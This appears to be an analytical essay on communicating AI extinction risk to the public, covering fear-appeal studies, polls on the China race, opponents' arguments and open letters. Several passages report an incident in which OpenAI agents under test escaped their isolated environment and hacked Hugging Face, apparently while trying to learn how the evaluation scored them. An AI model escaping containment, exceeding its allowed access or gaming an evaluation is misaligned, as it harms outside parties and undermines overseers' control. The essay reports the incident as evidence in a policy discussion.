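The campaigns against nuclear weapons are an obvious objection to the claim that people won't mobilise against extinction. Millions marched, and the 1983 television film *The Day After* showed American viewers the aftermath of a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to the public. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

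Nothing comparable has happened with AI, but since July 2026 safety advocates have had a smaller real incident to cite. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

Engagious happened to be testing messages at the time. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script in favour of safety rules. The firm expected that a speaker who began with familiar complaints would earn enough trust to raise stranger ones. The final script had four stages:

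- present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children;
- an emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident;
- future problems, from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others to AI that threatens humanity by itself;
- government action, including federal tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The first-round script described no real incident. To make catastrophe plausible, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed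 believable.

This result is promising, but it comes from small groups without a control. The people in August may have differed from those in July, and AI had been in the news in between. The script had also changed in other ways. It now included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not accepted about themselves, had been replaced with the better-received claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive. Researchers could isolate the effect of the incident by randomly assigning half the participants to hear the executives' warnings and half to hear about the incident, with everything else the same.

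The tests provide even less evidence about the order of topics. No group heard about the future dangers first, so the four-stage sequence may have succeeded because of its contents rather than their order. The same caution applies to the script that Engagious tested for the other side, which promised great gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants disbelieved many of the claims, but a better script might have persuaded them.

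In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only incident reports and federal testing may therefore not need to convince anyone about extinction. The extinction argument matters more for stronger demands, such as a halt to development, which are hard to justify by present harms alone.

An incident also has to support the claim a campaign uses it to make. METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, investigated the break-in and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The episode is good evidence that AI agents can break out of the limits their developers set and harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence that such agents would try to kill anyone. Opponents can easily rebut an advocate who blurs these two claims.

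Other small studies suggest that a concrete story may be enough, even if it is invented. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared stories about identifiable victims of AI. The most compelling was a hypothetical story about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the others came from real news reports. The nerve agent may account for that result as much as the storytelling does.

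In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. A story about humans gradually losing control produced the largest average increase in concern, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for an explanation of how an AI might pursue its goals too literally. The ranking is tentative, because differences as large as those among the four texts would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

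Wilson's main result, that 79% of readers became more concerned, deserves still less weight. The survey asked people whether the text had changed their concern, with three answer options for "more" and one for "less". A fifth of the sample were Wilson's friends and family. The AI Impacts survey, which compared estimates from before and after the reading, found far fewer increases.

### Fear and the belief that something can be done

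Extinction messages are *fear appeals*, which try to change behaviour by describing a danger. Health campaigns have used them for decades against smoking and unsafe driving. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential account of how they work. In her account, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they judge *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. If they believe both, they tend to act against the danger. Otherwise they still want to feel less afraid, so they avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the messenger is exaggerating.

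*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no message or a less frightening one, which would put the average person in the fear group ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired overall.

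That counts against the strongest form of the argument from mortality avoidance, in which a frightening message makes most people dismiss the danger. But most of the research concerned health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. No one can protect themselves from a rogue AI this way. They would have to believe that calling their representative could help pass a law, that companies would obey it and that other countries would not build the dangerous system instead. Participants in the Engagious tests doubted these steps. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits that the United States followed, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

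An Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

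| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between articles could be chance |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Highest after the fear article |
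| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fear and hopeful articles than in the control group |

The fear article raised the share who gave existential risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who gave it the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect. The hopeful article increased support for regulation partly because its readers thought regulation would work, but people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more.

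These explanations are less certain than the differences between the groups. Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings they caused, so people who felt afraid may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Each tone was represented by only one article, so any difference between the groups could also come from something else in the text. Johanna also acknowledges testing many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes chance findings more likely. The dissertation still suggests that the right amount of fear depends on what a campaign is demanding. A campaign for a pause has most to gain from alarm, while a campaign for a regulator can be more hopeful and should explain why regulation would work.

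*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little immediate effect. The experiment also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about severe risks from AI. After reading it, the 97 people whose answers counted took a much dimmer view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their beliefs about humans losing control of AI, which are the beliefs safety advocates most want to change.

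The same readers became less confident that safety testing can prevent harm. Hou and colleagues did not compare this change with the change in the other groups, and they asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so part of the drop may come from the questions. If the drop is real, it is a problem for advocates of mandatory testing, because the warning that convinces people of the danger could also convince them that testing won't work. A campaign that tests its messages should therefore measure both beliefs.

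## How opponents of the warnings argue

Some opponents of the warnings about AI deny that the danger is real, or say that the people describing it have other motives. Others might accept the danger but oppose regulation because they think it would help China, burden companies or delay cures. Advocates of light-touch regulation rely most on these arguments against regulation.

### The danger is speculative

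In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is imminent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as calling that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

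The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of the argument in 2024. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions of journeys. There are no comparable records for superhuman AI, and no accepted theory lets anyone calculate what it would do. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and informed people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base costly policies on such numbers.

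The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the bigger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. Even the superforecasters' figure implies about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. But the principle doesn't determine how much anyone should give up to avoid the danger, and people can imagine any number of unlikely disasters. An advocate still needs evidence that this one is more than imaginable, and the Hugging Face break-in provides only part of it.

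### The warnings are hype

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that stories about all-powerful AI flatter the companies that sell it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank that favors light-touch regulation, has made a similar complaint. It described the United States as in the grip of a "techno-panic" and cited OpenAI's claim in 2019 that its new text generator was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

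*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions each step of the hype argument. According to that argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from the harm AI does today. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. The analysis also challenges the claim that companies use talk of extinction as a cover for smaller harms, citing OpenAI's agreements with its staff, which restricted criticism of every kind, including warnings about catastrophe.

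A company's motives don't show whether its warning is true. Smoke alarm makers profit from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. The hype argument still gives listeners a reason to discount warnings from anyone who gains by them, whether through sales or rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It is much weaker against warnings from researchers who have nothing to sell.

### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

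Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argues that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. In its strongest form, the argument is that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because a committee with time for one hearing on AI must choose a subject, and so must a foundation with one grant to give.

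Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examining whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

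Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a given harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The first experiment covered capability, the second likelihood and impact, and the third all three. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. That many tests at the usual 5% threshold should be expected to produce three or four false positives, so the researchers also report results with a stricter correction.

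| Rating after reading about existential risk | Experiment | Change against control group | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
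| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

The alarming headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. The main sign of distraction was a 0.42-point fall in that concern in the second experiment, which the third did not reproduce. The third experiment's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

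People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which Hoes and Gilardi interpret as greater concern. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post on the study, objects that people can think a danger is less likely and still be just as concerned about it. The post also quotes Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument himself and now says he was wrong. He thinks the feared distraction has affected neither individuals' opinions nor the success of the groups that lobby for them. He also thinks safety advocates and AI ethics critics have benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they generally won't work together.

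The experiments tested only individuals, who could raise all their ratings at once, while editors have limited space and must choose what to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open who sets the agenda and where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

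The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Biden's order dealt with bias, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models, and ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work that focused largely on present harms. But Britain's summit at Bletchley Park that November concentrated on the most powerful systems. Nobody knows what these governments and foundations would have done if the public had heard less about extinction. Researchers could learn more by comparing hearings, grants and news coverage before and after bursts of publicity about existential risk.

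A commenter on the blog post raises the opposite possibility, that talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction. This would matter to safety advocates who lead with jobs. Researchers could test it with Hoes and Gilardi's public data, since one group in that study read only about immediate harms.

Some researchers reject the choice between addressing today's harms and preventing later catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make later catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country full of AI-generated falsehoods might respond worse to a pandemic. If so, some measures would help with both, though legislators would still have to decide which to pass first.

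### Rules would hand the lead to China

The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Technology companies have used this argument for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, according to Transformer, a website paid for by Andreessen's firm told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

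Those who take the race argument seriously argue that national rules bind only one side. If the rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful systems, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Even *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the race argument, cites the law professor Angela Zhang's view that China's lenient rules may give its companies a short-term advantage. Some people who fear advanced AI share the worry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a discussion at that year's World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

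One reply is that China isn't running the race Americans imagine. China's main plan for AI never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese leaders treat the technology as a means to economic and political goals. But several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and China's latest five-year plan promises to explore ways to develop it. This evidence weakens the claim of an all-out national sprint much more than the claim that Chinese companies are serious competitors. (It comes largely from Transformer, whose main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI.)

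Fear of China can lead people to support different policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites China as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Someone who wants to beat China might also support strict security rules for AI companies, to stop China from stealing their models.

Safety advocates also argue that winning is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contends that as governments come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI, self-interest could lead them to agree on a moratorium. That would follow if each government feared losing control more than being overtaken, and could check that the others were complying. The evidence that governments are moving this way is thin. It includes expert statements, public opinion, safety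 summits and Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. None of it shows much about what Chinese leaders believe.

### Polls and experiments on the China argument

Polls seem to disagree about how much Americans care about staying ahead of China. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), the answer to whether they care is "a resounding yes". Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in which most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The results in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) fall somewhere between the two.

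| Pollster and date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Rate its importance in words | 43% extremely or very important; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid |
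| Change Research, April 2026 | Choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead | Majority for stricter rules |

RAND and Pew both asked respondents for a rating, and much of the gap between their results comes from using different cutoffs. Counting Pew's "somewhat important" answers brings its total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%. The surveys were also a year apart.

A rating and a forced choice measure different things. Someone can sincerely rate American leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9, which contributes to RAND's "resounding yes", and then sincerely choose safety when Change Research asks them to pick one. Change Research's polling from March 2025 fits this explanation, since most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and most also wanted stricter rules at home. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, slightly under half considered competing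 with China highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times, far fewer than said the same of human control of AI.

A weakness of forced choices is that they ask people to accept a trade-off that may not exist. A voter who doubts that rules would cost America its lead can choose them without feeling that anything is being given up. The wording also matters, because few people will reject an option that sounds careful. Some of these polls also come from groups with a stake in the answer. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 survey, reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions, while 23% wanted it to race ahead of China. A coalition of artists and other creative workers commissioned the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

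The China argument also depends on America having a lead to lose, and most Americans don't think it has one. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was. The argument has more appeal among Republicans, 54% of whom called American leadership extremely or very important, than among Democrats, at 34%. The difference by age was even larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30.

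These polls show what people value, but not whether hearing about China changes their minds. Researchers tested that in an experiment with 2,000 Americans, part of a 2019 survey report, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups read one of these messages:

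- a national security official's call to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war;
- the same danger of war with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. Only the Musk message, and not the call to beat China, had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment, by 27% according to the chapter but "slightly" according to the report's executive summary.

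This is weak evidence that the China argument fails. The control group had also just read about an arms race, so the official's message contained little new information. The experiment was also about military spending, whereas today's argument is about safety rules. Many participants saw no conflict between cooperation and military investment, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment.

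In a newer experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries, including China and the United States, to compare invented proposals. People in all seven preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. The proposals didn't describe a foreign rival, however, so the experiment can't show what happens when an opponent brings one up. A direct test would show every participant a safety bill and show some participants, chosen at random, the claim that the bill would help China. Another group could read the claim together with a reply.

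Advocates who answer the China argument by calling for an international agreement face a divided public. In May 2026, a Fox News poll found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

### A patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation

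Doug Kelly, who heads the Meta-funded American Edge Project, warns that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and help China. He describes a real problem. A chatbot works the same way in every state, so its maker could face fifty definitions of a dangerous model and fifty reporting deadlines. A company with a large legal department can handle that more easily than a start-up. A big state such as California might also end up setting rules for people who have no vote there.

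These are good reasons to replace state laws with a national one, but weaker reasons to abolish them when Congress hasn't agreed on a replacement. Differing state laws can also be tolerable. Every state has its own law on when companies must tell customers about a data breach, and national companies comply with all of them, at some cost.

Voters don't appear especially attached to state regulators. In Fox News' December poll, about as many people wanted Congress to oversee AI as wanted state governments to do it. In May, 51% wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for regulation, against 39% for the states. But many object when politicians try to stop states from acting. In the Demand Progress poll that Common Dreams reported, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to resist such attempts, though Demand Progress was itself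 campaigning for them to do so. The patchwork argument may therefore work best alongside a national standard that voters consider strict enough. An experiment could test this by pairing the same argument with different national standards.

### The benefits are too large to delay

In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen compared slowing AI down to murder, arguing that some people would die whom AI could have saved. Even without that comparison, the argument has force for anyone waiting for a treatment.

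Disagreement about delaying AI depends partly on how much people think a delay would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a very generous assumption, then a safety rule that delays it by a year would forgo saving those 60 million people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it loses if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. People who think that chance is almost zero will see nothing to gain from waiting, while someone who puts it at 10% might accept the delay but should still explain how people would use the extra year to make AI safer. Many proposed rules, such as incident reporting, would cause much shorter delays or none.

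Other critics worry that talk of risk makes people slow to use AI they already have. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an argument that such talk in the West justifies constraints and leaves institutions unsure of policy, while China's government gives its institutions clearer direction. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* (2026) cites Stanford University figures in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. It also warns that optimism can be hard to tell from fear among Chinese people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

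Good news about AI can change what Americans think of it, at least on the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to a short text about AI and the environment. The positive text said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. The negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each text had two versions, one citing a scientist and the other a news article.

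On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points. According to the study's abstract, the positive text lowered support, but the fall was only 4.2 points, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time. Only the version of the positive text that cited a news article had a statistically significant effect, lowering support by 6 points.

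Average support in the control group was about 42, so people who read good news still clearly favored regulation. Their support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling also rose by about 15 points. The study was about environmental rules, and people might respond differently to good news when the rules are about catastrophe.

Brodeur and colleagues' positive text made narrow claims and gave a source, unlike the sweeping optimistic script that met with disbelief in the Engagious focus groups. Specific claims may be easier to believe, though nobody has compared the two approaches in one experiment. Advocates of light regulation would also need to show that people who expect more from AI want fewer rules for it. Brodeur and colleagues found a large change in people's expectations of AI but little change in their support for rules.

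## Who delivers the message: experts, company heads and unexpected allies

Hardly anyone can check a claim about superhuman AI themselves, so people often judge instead whether the speaker understands the subject, has a reason to mislead them and is on their side. Safety advocates have therefore worked hard to collect signatures from eminent scientists, political opponents and people who build the technology. Experiments suggest that an expert's name adds little once people have read an argument, while a party leader's position can matter a great deal.

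### Expertise, trust and cost

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines changed more students' minds when it was credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer than when it was credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The difference had disappeared four weeks later.

A speaker with little prestige can still persuade people by arguing against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and two colleagues, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he called for tougher courts than when he called for more lenient ones. Listeners can't easily attribute such a statement to self-interest, so the obvious explanation is that the speaker believes it. But a sincere person can still be wrong, so campaigners prefer speakers who also have expertise.

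The speaker seems to matter less when people read a full argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and naming an AI as the author did not weaken them. Brodeur and colleagues also found that texts about AI and the environment had similar effects whether they cited a scientist or a news article.

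An open letter, by contrast, reaches most people as a headline and a few famous names. With no argument to assess, they may rely more on who signed it, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Four open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newly released model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the list eventually passed 30,000 names. The mix of researchers and entrepreneurs helped show that the worry had spread well beyond a few online writers. But no leading company announced a pause, and four months later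 Musk launched his own AI company, which made the letter easier to dismiss.

That May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Their support made it harder for opponents to call the fear of extinction a fringe belief, though some called the statement hype.

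When Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities polled 2,503 Americans that June, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that dissenters most often objected that other problems deserved priority. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The statement's comparison with nuclear war may have reduced support among people who accepted that there was a danger but didn't think it was so urgent.

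Britain held its summit on the most powerful AI systems five months after the statement. The statement probably made the subject more respectable, but ChatGPT and the pause letter had already put it in the news. Signing did not commit the companies to anything, and they went on building stronger models.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", AI that outsmarts humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Hardin's announcement for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers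 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also listed the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute presented the support of both Bannon and Rice as a sign that Republicans and Democrats want rules for AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The letter has not led to a ban, and according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump has chosen a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine new models before release.

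The fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), came from inside the companies. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and therefore asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

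akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on its first day. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A list that crossed company lines showed that the worry was not one firm's marketing. It did not show what most employees think. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes an estimate that about 4% of staff at the three best-represented companies had signed, ranging from about 10% at Anthropic to 2% at Google DeepMind. Many of the others may never have seen the letter, or may do jobs unrelated to research.

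Over the next two months, several of the signatories' goals seemed to move closer. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up (Seul, Kully and Serafino, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, 2026). Other company heads backed him. On 29 September several companies signed a White House accord (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). They promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the audits, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also consists of company promises, whereas the letter had asked for an international effort.

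The letter's influence on this is hard to isolate. It appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that news alone could have produced the same response. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for international coordination on slowing development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By November, the federal centre that tests AI models still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

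A letter can also be useful to the people who sign it, even if it doesn't persuade the public. An employee who privately wants a slowdown may keep quiet for fear of being the only one. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity", so that officials could not divide the companies by making each fear the other would give in. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

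### Short texts and specific demands

Every claim added to a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign it, but a letter that almost anyone can sign may not require anyone to change what they do.

| Letter | Who should act | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments | No training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction, May 2023 | Nobody named | Treating the danger as a global priority |
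| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody named | A ban until scientists agree on safety and the public consents |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | Support for an international effort to build tools for slowing down |

The pause letter's outcome was the easiest to check, and six months later the letter had clearly failed. The extinction statement could not fail in the same way, which helps explain why heads of AI companies were willing to sign it. Those companies' leaders did not sign the demand for a ban on superintelligence, but some signed a request in July 2026 to prepare for slowing down.

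Mowshowitz thinks the July letter came close to the best available compromise. He credits its drafters with asking for preparation now rather than a slowdown now, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and leaving out the full extent of the danger. As a result, people could sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature or doubted that AI might kill everyone.

Nate Soares welcomed the letter but said it softened the truth. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might provide. He also pointed out that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents hacking companies, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. Soares wanted the text to mention an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of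 control". Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was better but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

Whether a letter should be vague depends on its purpose. Vague wording can help get a meeting with a legislator, but it becomes a weakness when the legislator asks what to put in the bill, because the signatories may disagree. Opponents can also answer that question with proposals of their own. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) accepts that racing to build self-improving AI is dangerous, but argues that companies should respond by devoting at least 75% of their computing power to serving customers and researchers.

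Letters are also easy to produce, and other camps write them. Days before *Pacing the Frontier*, technology companies and others published a letter defending AI models that anyone can download. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed it. As such letters multiply, the public can probably learn less from the existence of another one than from who signed it and what they gave up by signing.

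### Company heads and departing employees

Unusually for company heads, Altman and Amodei have both said that the technology they sell could be catastrophic. Courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony about a damaging admission, on the theory that people seldom say things against their own interest unless they believe them. By that reasoning, an executive's warning should count for more than a campaigner's, because it could frighten away customers, invite regulation and provide evidence for a lawsuit. Executives also see unreleased models that outsiders can't examine.

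Critics instead see company heads' warnings as hype that advertises a powerful product and may bring rules that burden smaller rivals. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for such a "moat." A Townhall columnist questions the credibility of laboratory heads, saying they spent years promising to end disease and poverty, but the public has mostly received frightening forecasts and hacking incidents.

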